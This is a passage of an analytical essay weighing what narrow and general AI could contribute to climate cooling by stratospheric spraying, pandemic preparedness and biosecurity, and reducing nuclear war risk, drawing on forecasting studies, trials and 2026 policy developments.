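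Third, by UNEP's figures, each decade of emissions at the current level raises peak warming by about 0.2°C. If AGI eliminated emissions ten years earlier than people with narrow tools could, it would prevent roughly that much warming. That would save a great many lives and might prevent an ice sheet from passing its threshold. But it is a modest reduction in a risk that was unlikely to be catastrophic, and people would have to weigh it against whatever chance of catastrophe AGI brings. An AGI that made economies grow much faster would also need a great deal of energy, some of which would come from gas and coal until the grid was clean.

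The case is stronger for the unlikely worst outcomes. If the climate proved unusually sensitive to greenhouse gases, people might need to remove huge amounts of carbon within a few decades, which the present industry could not do. Faster research and construction would then be worth much more. But people would see such an emergency coming over years, so they would have time to build new tools.

### Reflecting sunlight

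In such an emergency, governments could also try to cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The best-known method is spraying sulphur dioxide from aircraft into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, where it forms tiny reflective droplets. Volcanoes do this naturally, and after Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, the world cooled by about half a degree for a year or two.

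The method looks cheap, with most estimates in the billions of dollars a year, compared with the $2.1 trillion that the world invested in clean energy in 2025. It would not remove any carbon dioxide, so the oceans would keep acidifying. It could also shift rainfall and damage the ozone layer. If people stopped spraying suddenly, for example because of a war, much of the warming it had masked would return within a decade or two, which would be far harder to adapt to than gradual warming.

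AI could make it safer to study spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. A full climate model can need weeks on a supercomputer to simulate one spraying plan. A narrow AI model trained on the results can imitate it far more quickly, so researchers could compare thousands of plans and look for the one that least harms the monsoon. A general system might add more by searching for side effects that cross several fields, such as a change in rainfall that alters harvests and then the spread of disease. Both kinds of AI would have a serious weakness, because they would learn mainly from existing climate models and a few volcanic eruptions, and there are no observations of the effects of 50 years of spraying.

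Researchers need outdoor experiments to fill that gap, and public opposition has stopped some of those experiments. A Harvard team planned to test its equipment over northern Sweden in 2021, but the test did not go ahead after Saami and environmental groups objected, and Harvard ended the project in 2024. More intelligence would not have persuaded people who objected to the purpose of the research.

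No country can stop global warming alone by cutting emissions, but one large country could cool the world alone, or at least begin to, by spraying reflective particles into the atmosphere. Governments would not agree on how far to cool it, because a hot country might want a temperature that a cold one considers harmful. Countries would blame the spraying for any drought that followed, whatever its real cause, and some of the governments involved have nuclear weapons. An AI that could identify which droughts the spraying had caused would help, provided that both sides trusted it. But a safer and cheaper method of spraying would also tempt a government to start without asking the others. Even if an AI calculated the temperature that would do the least total harm, countries that preferred another one would have little reason to accept it.

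## Pandemics

Natural and engineered pandemics raise different questions about AI, although some outbreaks are hard to classify as either. The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to one from the early 1950s, which suggests that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Scientists still disagree about how covid-19 began.

For natural pandemics, the main question is how much AI would improve the response. With engineered pathogens, AI could help attackers as well as defenders, and attackers can study the defences in advance. Once people fall ill, the work is much the same in both cases. Somebody has to notice the outbreak, design a vaccine or drug, test it, mass-produce it and get it to patients.

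### From outbreak to vaccination

In late December 2019, software that scans news reports flagged an unusual pneumonia in the Chinese city of Wuhan. Chinese laboratories had decoded the virus's whole genome by 2 January, but the health ministry had restricted publication. The rest of the world first saw the genome on 11 January, when a team in Shanghai released it without permission. Such delays matter because an outbreak that doubles every three days grows eightfold in nine days.

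Governments have reasons not to report outbreaks. When scientists in Botswana and South Africa reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa within days. Many countries also lack the equipment and trained staff to sequence samples. Detection is therefore limited by both international agreement and skilled labour, and better software would mostly help with the labour.

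The American company Moderna finished designing its covid-19 vaccine two days after the virus's genome was published. The table shows how long the other steps took.

| Date | Step | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | The Shanghai team publishes the genome | 0 |
| 13 January | Moderna settles the vaccine's design | 2 |
| 7 February | Moderna finishes the first batch for trials | 27 |
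| 16 March | The first volunteer receives a dose | 65 |
| 27 July | The final trial begins, with about 30,000 people | 198 |
| 16 November | Moderna reports the first results | 310 |
| 18 December | The American regulator authorises emergency use | 342 |

A perfect design tool would have saved at most two of the 342 days, or 0.6 per cent, while publishing the genome promptly would have saved nine.

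Most of the time went on trials. In the final trial, half the volunteers received the vaccine and half a placebo, and Moderna then had to wait for some of them to catch the virus. It made its first analysis after 95 had fallen ill, 90 in the placebo group and 5 in the vaccine group, which gave an efficacy of 1 − 5/90, or about 94 per cent. How long such a trial takes depends on the number of volunteers and how fast the virus is spreading around them, and a better vaccine doesn't make people in the placebo group fall ill any sooner.

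The regulator also required at least two months of safety data after the second dose for half of the volunteers. The second dose came four weeks after the first, so these two intervals alone took about three months. That wait is a physical limit, although regulators choose how much follow-up to require.

Manufacturing was another physical limit. The American government paid companies to make doses before anybody knew whether the vaccines worked, which saved months, but factories still ran short of ingredients and equipment. The main limit on distribution was getting governments and individuals to agree. India, home to the world's largest vaccine manufacturer, held back exports in 2021 during its own wave of infections, and the international programme for poorer countries lost much of its expected supply. By the end of that year, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received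 a dose. In rich countries, many people who could have had the vaccine refused it.

### What better design could still do

Moderna could work so fast because of earlier research. Its vaccine carries genetic instructions for one protein of the virus, which the body makes and learns to recognise. Scientists had spent years studying MERS, a related coronavirus, and had worked out how to hold the same protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognise. Design could take far longer for an unfamiliar kind of virus. Scientists identified HIV in 1983 and still have no vaccine against it. Better design tools would help much more in such cases, which might include an engineered pathogen.

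Better candidates would also mean fewer failed trials. Merck abandoned two covid-19 vaccines in January 2021 after early tests, and one from the German company CureVac, an mRNA vaccine like Moderna's, turned out to be only about 48 per cent effective. If researchers test candidates one at a time, raising each one's chance of working from 1 in 4 to 1 in 2 would cut the average number they need to test from four to two. In 2020 governments paid for many candidates at once instead, but they might not do so for a smaller outbreak.

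Design affects the later stages too. Moderna's vaccine contained 100 micrograms of RNA per dose and Pfizer and BioNTech's contained 30, so Pfizer could make about three times as many doses from the same amount of RNA. A vaccine that worked after one dose would shorten the trial by four weeks, and one that needed no freezer would reach more villages. Drugs usually take longer to design than this kind of vaccine, so AI could save more time on them. Pfizer's chemists first made the active ingredient of the covid-19 drug Paxlovid in July 2020, and the regulator authorised it 17 months later.

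The largest gain would come from vaccines designed and tested before an outbreak. Scientists at the University of Cambridge used AI to look for a weak point that many coronaviruses share. Cara's *Researchers Are Using AI to Create Vaccines—and It's Working* (2026) reports that the resulting vaccine passed its first human trial in June 2026, appearing safe and producing an immune response to several coronaviruses. Gavi's *World’s first AI‑designed vaccine explained* (2026) describes it as the first vaccine designed entirely by AI to be tested in people.

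The trial had begun in December 2021, so even this first, small test ran for more than four years before its results were reported. An immune response is also weaker evidence than protection, and nobody can run a trial of protection against a virus that does not yet exist. Companies would have little reason to make such a vaccine, since few people will pay for protection against a disease that nobody has. Governments could pay, as they do for armies, but they would have to keep paying through years without an outbreak.

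### Protection against any germ

Some defences work whatever the pathogen is. A well-fitting respirator filters out at least 95 per cent of fine particles, and ventilation dilutes whatever an infected person breathes out. Engineers often estimate the chance of catching an airborne disease in a shared room as 1 − e^(−*k*/*V*), where *V* is the supply of clean air and *k* combines how much infectious material people breathe out, how fast others breathe it in and how long they stay. If *k*/*V* is 0.5, the chance is about 39 per cent. Doubling the clean air reduces it to 22 per cent, and supplying ten times as much reduces it to 5 per cent.

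Far-ultraviolet lamps could reduce airborne microbes as much as a large supply of clean air would. Their light, at a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, damages microbes but barely penetrates human skin. In 2022 British and American researchers tested the lamps in a room-sized chamber while continuously spraying in bacteria, and the number of live bacteria in the air fell by about 98 per cent within minutes. There is much less evidence from ordinary buildings. Researchers also have to check the lamps' long-term effects on eyes and limit the ozone they produce.

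These measures do not have to be perfect, because an epidemic shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If that number starts at 2.5, measures that together cut transmission by more than 60 per cent are enough. A more contagious disease would need a deeper cut, and these measures would not help much against a disease that spreads mainly by touch or through insects.

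Public works can protect people from a disease before its cause is well understood. London built a new sewer system in the 1860s, when many of the people responsible still thought that bad smells caused cholera. The city's last large outbreak, in 1866, struck mainly a district that the system did not yet fully serve. Clean indoor air could similarly protect people from a pathogen that no scientist had ever seen. The obstacles are mostly money and construction. Landlords pay for ventilation that benefits their tenants, and a stockpile of respirators seems wasteful until it is needed. AI has little to add beyond modelling airflow or testing lamp materials, and narrow programs could do both.

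### Preparedness in late 2026

In 2021 the G7 governments backed the 100 Days Mission, a plan to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. Meeting that target would require cutting about 240 days from Moderna's schedule. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) concludes that 100 days is not yet achievable in many areas.

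The report finds different obstacles for each kind of product. Developers of diagnostic tests struggle to obtain pathogen samples, face different rules in different countries and expect weak sales. Few antiviral drugs reach mid-stage trials, and several programmes have stopped because interest faded as the outbreaks subsided. Vaccines are the best funded, but supply chain problems, public distrust and unstable budgets still hold them back. Mona Nemer, who chairs the secretariat, worries most about "the widening gap between what science can do" and what politics and finance allow.

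That gap grew in 2025, when the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and France all cut spending on international health and research. The American government closed Project NextGen, which was developing better covid-19 vaccines, and a network of centres looking for antiviral drugs. But nine African countries now have medicines regulators that meet a high WHO standard, several African manufacturers are expanding, and a new coalition for developing antiviral drugs was due to start work in 2026. The secretariat says these gains are too small to make up for the cuts. Its own mandate ends in March 2027.

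The main diplomatic effort is the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which member states adopted on 20 May 2025 and which WHO describes as legally binding. It cannot enter into force until countries finish an annex under which they would share pathogen samples and genetic data quickly, and in return get faster and fairer access to the resulting products. Countries have disagreed about such sharing since at least 2007, when Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO, objecting that foreign companies used such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford.

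Governments had hoped to finish the annex by May 2026, but the new target is May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that delegates at the September talks were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover, what a country must do when it finds one, and which laboratories and databases should take part. In November the Brazilian ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026).

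AI could speed up some of the drafting. The central bargain is harder, because companies and rich countries would give up some control over products that everyone will want at the same time. The samples also matter for AI, since a program cannot design a vaccine against a virus whose genome a government is withholding.

### What specialised programs have achieved

Researchers can use the shape of a viral protein to work out where an antibody might attach. In early 2020, laboratories took several weeks to determine the shape of the coronavirus's main protein by experiment. AlphaFold and similar programs can now predict many protein shapes in minutes, although the predictions still need checking. When a researcher picks a patch on the virus, newer programs can propose a protein that should stick to it.

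South Korea approved a covid-19 vaccine built around a computer-designed protein particle in June 2022, about two and a half years after the virus appeared. Design methods have improved a lot since then, but specialists disagree about how far. A 2026 review, *Nanobodies in biomedicine*, finds that new programs have had relatively high success rates in designing nanobodies (small antibody fragments) from scratch. *NanoDeNovo*, a 2025 paper whose team designed nanobodies against a poliovirus strain, still calls the task a computational challenge and notes that many researchers lack access to the best tools.

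Red Queen Bio, a start-up backed by OpenAI, is using AI to design antibodies against bird flu and viruses that have not yet emerged, and has raised $36 million (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI-backed Red Queen Bio designs antibodies with AI*). Antibodies protect people immediately, while vaccines take weeks, but antibodies can stop working when a virus mutates. By early 2023, new variants had made every antibody against the coronavirus that the American regulator had authorised ineffective. A tool that could quickly repair antibodies would therefore be valuable if regulators accepted the repaired versions without full new trials.

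Other programs try to predict how a virus will change. In 2023 a team led by Harvard researchers reported that its program EVEscape, trained only on data from before the pandemic, predicted the coronavirus's escape mutations about as well as large laboratory experiments. VaxSeer, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helps choose the strains for the yearly influenza vaccine. When its developers tested it on ten past seasons, its choices for one major type of influenza were a better match than WHO's in nine of them. They estimated the match from laboratory data, so the test does not show how many illnesses the better choices would have prevented.

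Genomic surveillance, the routine sequencing of genetic material in samples from patients or sewage, supplies the data for such forecasts. Software sorts the sequences into families and shows which are spreading. It can also flag unfamiliar sequences that are becoming more common, which could reveal an engineered pathogen before doctors recognise a new disease. Early warning is valuable because an outbreak that doubles every three days grows about a thousandfold in a month. The supply of samples limits this work more than the software does, since somebody has to pay for sequencing even in years when it finds nothing.

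### General agents that run the specialised tools

Scientists need time and training to use such programs together. Kyle Swanson, James Zou, John Pak and their colleagues at Stanford University and the research institute Biohub tested whether general language models could do that work, and published the results in *Nature* in July 2025.

*The Virtual Lab* is a team of AI agents built on a general language model. One agent acts as the lead scientist, setting agendas, drawing conclusions and directing specialist agents, such as an immunologist and a machine-learning expert. Another agent looks for errors. A human researcher gives the team its goal, which in this case was to find nanobodies that would bind to recent variants of the coronavirus.

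The agents modified four known nanobodies rather than design new ones from scratch. They combined three specialised programs. A model trained on protein sequences suggested changes, a version of AlphaFold predicted how each altered nanobody would fit against the virus, and an older program called Rosetta estimated how tightly it would bind. The team ranked the candidates by a weighted score and ended up with 92 designs. According to Stanford University (2025), this took the AI laboratory only a few days.

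Pak's laboratory then made and tested the designs. Most were easy to produce, and two bound better to recent variants. In Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job*, Pak called the agents' plan quite creative but also very reasonable. Binding is an early step in developing a treatment, and the experiment did not show that the nanobodies would treat anybody. The researchers also did not give the same task to a human team for comparison.

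This result supports both those who expect narrow tools to help and those who expect general AI to help. Specialised programs did the calculations, which no language model could have done alone. The general model supplied knowledge of several fields and connected the programs, which saves labour in laboratories without an immunologist or programmer. The system had some autonomy, but people chose the goal and did the experiments, so it was closer to a tool than to AGI.

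General models have since moved further into laboratory work. In late 2025 OpenAI and Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 propose experiments, study the results and revise its ideas while scientists did the physical work, and the model greatly improved a routine procedure. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI went further with GPT-6.2, testing whether it could predict the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments, invent new computational methods for biology and carry out a simulated laboratory workflow by itself. OpenAI ran these as safety tests because creative scientific ability could also help someone do harm.

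A more capable system could save time outside the design stage. Moderna needed 133 days between its first volunteer and the start of its final trial, and some of that went on analysis, planning and paperwork. If general AI had halved both that period and the month or so between the first results and authorisation, the whole process would still have taken about 260 days. Reaching 100 days would require trial sites that are ready before the outbreak, and probably regulators willing to authorise a vaccine for people at high risk on earlier evidence. Amodei, who hopes AI will speed up biology, lists human constraints of roughly this kind.

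The case for general AI is stronger when the pathogen is unlike anything scientists have studied. Designing countermeasures might then take months or years, and thousands of AI agents pursuing different ideas could shorten that time. But biosecurity experts worry about the same ability to guide people through unfamiliar biology.

### Whether AI makes engineered pandemics likelier

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk for 2028 at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

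Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's model o3 had reached it by April 2025. In another comparison, cited by METR (2026), o3 beat 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. Taken literally, these results would mean that the risk has already increased fivefold. But the participants were guessing how much a test score would matter in practice, and answering written questions well does not give anyone the manual skill needed for laboratory work.

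Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble part of the work of producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use leading AI models from mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. Four people (5.2 per cent) in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the other group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

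The AI group got further on average through the intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the trial rules out a very large effect for those models and users, but it cannot distinguish a modest benefit from none. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

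The result surprised most forecasters. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict it, and the median guess was that 27 per cent of the AI group would succeed. The virologists' guess of 40 per cent was the furthest from the result. After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They said they would roughly double their estimate if a later trial found AI users five times as likely to succeed.

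Later trials may well find a larger effect. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Many participants had failed partly because the models gave them wrong advice on planning, before manual skill mattered. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. This weakens the reassuring interpretation of the trial, that a lack of practical know-how would stop novices however good the models became.

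The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have training. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its model Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic blocked them, but Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that no law required it to. The cases do not prove that any of the scientists meant harm, but they show that a company may have to judge intentions from a conversation, which is hard because defensive research often looks like dangerous research.

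Narrow models carry this risk too. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* notes that many organisations are already building narrow models with strong biological abilities. These models mostly help people who know how to use them, so they add less to what a novice can do. That protection might fade, because agents like those in the Virtual Lab, which can run specialised programs for an immunologist, could also run them for someone without that training. Some developers train their biological models without data on viruses that infect people, which lowers the danger but somewhat hinders vaccine research.

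On balance, AI has probably raised the risk of an engineered pandemic, though nobody can measure well by how much. More capable general models would probably raise it further unless their developers and governments control access. That added risk has to be weighed against any benefit the same models bring to vaccine development.

### Safeguards and the screening of DNA orders

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its experts what would reduce the danger. In a scenario in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, their median estimate of the yearly risk was 1.25 per cent. It fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies kept their models under their own control and protected them against users who try to trick them, and if the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. On these figures, fairly ordinary safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of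 the added risk, though the estimates are guesses about a hypothetical world.

Screening of DNA orders takes place when a design on a computer has to be made into physical DNA. Laboratories commonly buy made-to-order DNA from specialist companies. A supplier that screens checks who the customer is and uses software to compare the order with known dangerous sequences. A person then reviews suspicious orders. The software is narrow, and the job needs no general intelligence beyond the reviewer's.

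Screening was voluntary for most suppliers until recently. On 5 November 2026 the American government issued a policy that requires researchers with federal funding to buy DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers that screen. It takes effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the policy. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he doubts that the agency that must carry out the policy will have enough money.

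The U.S. DNA screening policy does not cover privately funded buyers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could close this gap with legislation that lawmakers have already drafted. The policy also does not bind other countries, but Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks that foreign suppliers who want American customers may adopt the same standards without a treaty. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules. Hopkins finds unusually broad support for screening in the United States, from both parties and the industry, which makes it one of the few measures against a catastrophic risk that can proceed without a global agreement.

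*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants legitimate researchers to keep getting DNA cheaply and easily, since a rule that slowed vaccine laboratories would defeat part of its purpose.

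AI also makes screening harder, because biological design programs can produce proteins that do not closely resemble anything on a list of known dangers. Suppliers therefore have to keep improving their software. Google DeepMind has built a prototype that marks AI-designed proteins with a hidden signature without impairing their function. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* suggests that the signature could give suppliers more confidence in what they ship. The signature would mainly help clear legitimate orders, because someone with bad intentions could use a program that does not add one.

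Screening also does nothing about natural pandemics or pathogens that people obtain in other ways. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, supports it as one measure among many. She would put more money into vaccine research and hospital readiness, which would help wherever the next pandemic came from.

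## Nuclear war

Nine countries own about 12,000 nuclear warheads, and the United States and Russia have nearly nine-tenths of them. Nobody has used one in war since 1945. Engineers know how to dismantle these weapons, so governments could remove the danger without new discoveries if they all wanted to. How much AI could help depends on why governments keep the weapons, and on whether AI would make war less likely while they do.

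### How a nuclear war could start

A government might start a nuclear war deliberately, with accurate information about what its enemy was doing. The usual fear is escalation, in which a country losing a conventional war fires a small nuclear weapon to frighten its enemy into stopping, and the enemy fires back.

A war could also start by mistake, if leaders wrongly believed they were under attack and retaliated. In September 1983 a Soviet warning satellite showed five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. The satellite had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Leaders have little time to catch such errors, since a missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and one from a nearby submarine takes much less.

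Finally, a weapon could explode without any order from a leader. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of the steps towards detonation.

The main restraint on nuclear war is deterrence. The larger powers keep some of their weapons on submarines or mobile launchers that an enemy would struggle to find, so they could retaliate even after a surprise attack. There is also a strong taboo against using nuclear weapons, and governments have hotlines and procedures for checking warnings. These restraints have worked so far, but that is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year since 1945, the world would have had a 44 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without one.

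In a Forecasting Research Institute study, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of prediction, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent, or roughly 0.24 and 0.05 per cent a year. The experts disagreed widely, and a quarter of them answered 18.5 per cent or more.

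If a deliberate nuclear attack happened before 2030, the median expert would think a catastrophe on that scale four times as likely. A mistaken launch would make the median expert think it three times as likely, and an accidental explosion would not change the estimate. Experts thought a mistaken launch about as likely as a deliberate attack, whereas superforecasters thought a deliberate attack five times as likely as a mistaken launch. In *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a forecasting exercise from 2022, participants thought an accident or false alarm the most likely route to nuclear escalation. This disagreement matters for AI because better software might prevent a mistake but would do much less to stop a leader who had decided to attack.

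### Arms control after New START

The New START treaty took effect in 2011. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, mainly on long-range missiles, and let each side inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of covid-19 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though it said it would keep to the limits.

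New START expired on 5 February 2026. Two days later, in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, the arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2026) noted that for the first time in decades the United States and Russia had no agreed limit on their strategic weapons. They also mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a successor.

No successor has followed. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep observing the main limits while they negotiated a new agreement. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called instead for a new era of arms control that would include China. By August Russia saw no point in further proposals, according to a source cited in the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее»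 стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

The leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no timetable. China has long resisted formal talks because its arsenal is far smaller than those of the other two, as Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) explain in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, says the same three countries, with Britain and France, have held a dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

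The governments failed to agree on nuclear limits because a limit on two countries looks worse to Washington as China's arsenal grows, while a limit on all three could leave China permanently behind. They did not lack ideas, since American and Russian officials already knew how to write and check a treaty, and Washington only had to accept Putin's offer. A clever formula, perhaps with different kinds of limit for each country, might satisfy all three, but diplomats can think of such formulas without general AI.

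### The measures that experts recommend

Williams and colleagues also asked how much six general policies would reduce the risk, and how likely governments were to adopt each one if they had about three years to decide. The table gives the median answers.

| Policy | Cut in risk (experts) | Cut in risk (superforecasters) | Chance of adoption (experts) | Chance of adoption (superforecasters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
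| Secure crisis communications network for all nuclear states | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Failsafe reviews | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| Assessment of the risks from AI | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
| Ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
| End of the US president's sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| Treaty to stop making material for weapons | 9% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
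| All six together | 50% | 42% | | |

A crisis communications network would let leaders talk to each other securely, in pairs or in a group. In a failsafe review, a government looks for ways its own systems could cause a mistaken launch, and fixes them. Neither requires a scientific advance. But with a 15 per cent chance of adoption, the network's expected effect is to reduce the risk by only about 4 per cent. The median expert thought that even a $500 million campaign would raise that chance only to 25 per cent.

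These numbers are informed guesses, and few of the participants came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Some doubted that the network would do much, since governments have ignored hotlines before. A government can carry out a failsafe review of its own systems without a rival's permission, but participants who expected little progress on these reviews thought that governments had little incentive to agree to one and that North Korea and Israel were unlikely to take part.

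Even a perfect technical solution, such as a missile defence that stopped every warhead, might make matters worse. A country with such a defence could attack without fearing retaliation, so its rivals would have reason to strike before the system was ready or to build far more weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences by treaty in 1972 largely for this reason, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

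### Satellites, earthquakes and false alarms

Narrow tools can help governments watch one another and check their own warnings. Satellite images show construction, vehicles and changes at a site. In 2021 American researchers using commercial images found about 120 missile silos under construction in the Chinese desert near Yumen. Software can make such searches much faster. In 2017 researchers at the University of Missouri trained a program to search about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China for anti-aircraft missile sites. With its help, people needed 42 minutes on average instead of 60 hours, and were just as accurate, at about 90 per cent.

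However, satellite images cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile. Under New START, inspectors chose a missile at short notice, the host country opened the missile's nose, and the inspectors counted the warheads under covers that hid their design. Better image recognition cannot replace these inspections, so counting warheads requires the host country's consent.

Governments can already detect nuclear tests very well. An underground explosion pushes outwards in all directions and mainly produces waves that compress the rock, while an earthquake slides rock sideways along a fault and produces stronger shearing waves. Seismologists tell the two apart by comparing these waves, and other stations test the air for radioactive gases. An international network detected North Korea's first test in 2006, although its yield was below one kiloton, a small fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's.

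Very small explosions are harder to detect if an earthquake happens at the same time. Researchers at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, reported in 2025 that a method detected a 1.7-tonne buried explosion 97 per cent of the time, but only 37 per cent of the time when its signals overlapped with those of a nearby earthquake. AI that separated the signals would help, but nobody can demand an inspection of a suspicious site under the treaty banning nuclear tests until the treaty takes effect. It has not done so because nine countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States, China and Russia, have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification.

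Early-warning satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars then track the objects in flight. A program could learn to tell a missile from a sunlit cloud and compare several sources in seconds, but it would have to learn from test launches and simulations because nobody has recorded a nuclear missile attack.

Because attacks are so rare, most alarms from even a good warning system are false. Suppose a system catches nearly every attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 100,000, an alarm means a real attack only about 1 per cent of the time. A program that made false alarms ten times rarer would raise this to about 9 per cent. In a severe crisis, when the chance of attack that day might be 1 in 100, an alarm would mean a real attack 91 per cent of the time with the first system and 99 per cent with the second. The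 second system is safer because leaders face a tenth as many false alarms, but in a crisis they would almost certainly believe the few that remained.

Each country can improve its own warning system alone, but sharing the data would require an agreement. Shared data might let one side reassure the other that no missiles were on the way. In 2000 the United States and Russia signed an agreement for a joint warning centre in Moscow, but it never opened.

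### What general AI might add

General AI could reduce the risk of nuclear war by changing how governments deal with each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), which mostly warns about AGI, lists several ways this might happen. AGI could give leaders better information and help them monitor agreements. It might be less prone to the biases that make people misjudge an enemy, and it might let countries make promises they could not break. Faster growth could also leave countries with less to fight over.

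Experiments in which AI drafted statements that groups of ordinary people could accept give some support to the idea of an AI adviser with no national loyalty, but arms control is a harder test. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight leading language models would recommend that a country cooperate with various agreements limiting nuclear weapons. Two models recommended against cooperation about 70 per cent of the time, while another recommended it 59 per cent of the time. When "none of the above" was an option on a small sample of these questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers. Each time they proposed cooperation with conditions, which is sensible advice that most ambassadors would also have given.

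The political scientist Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, doubts that better advice would change much. Lindsay argues that AI can improve predictions but cannot replace the judgement about goals and values that guides military decisions. A good adviser could tell a president how likely a blockade was to lead to war, but the president would still have to decide how much risk to accept to protect an ally's independence. This argument does not depend on Lindsay's prediction that AGI will almost certainly never arrive, which looks less plausible now than it did a year ago.

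Better crisis forecasts could help a leader notice that a threat was about to backfire. AI systems now forecast ordinary political events about as well as professionals, but forecasters of nuclear crises have almost nothing to learn from. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated a Londoner's chance of being killed by a Russian nuclear weapon in the following month. The highest estimate was about four million times the lowest, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025).

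It would take a great many crises to settle such disagreements. Suppose one system estimates the chance of nuclear war at 1 per cent in each crisis and another at 0.1 per cent. The chance of 20 crises passing without nuclear war would be 82 per cent on the first estimate and 98 per cent on the second, so that outcome would do little to show which was right. A leader would have to trust a forecast that nobody could check, however intelligent the system was.

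Verification without revealing secrets looks more promising, and physicists have already worked out part of it. Inspectors want to know that an object awaiting destruction is a real warhead, while its owner wants to hide the design. In a method that researchers at Princeton proposed in 2014, a beam of neutrons passes through the object into a row of detectors. The owner secretly preloads each detector with a count of *N* − *x*, where *x* is the number of neutrons that a genuine warhead would let through to that point. A genuine warhead adds *x*, so every detector ends on *N* and the inspector learns nothing about the design. A fake would leave some detectors with a different count.

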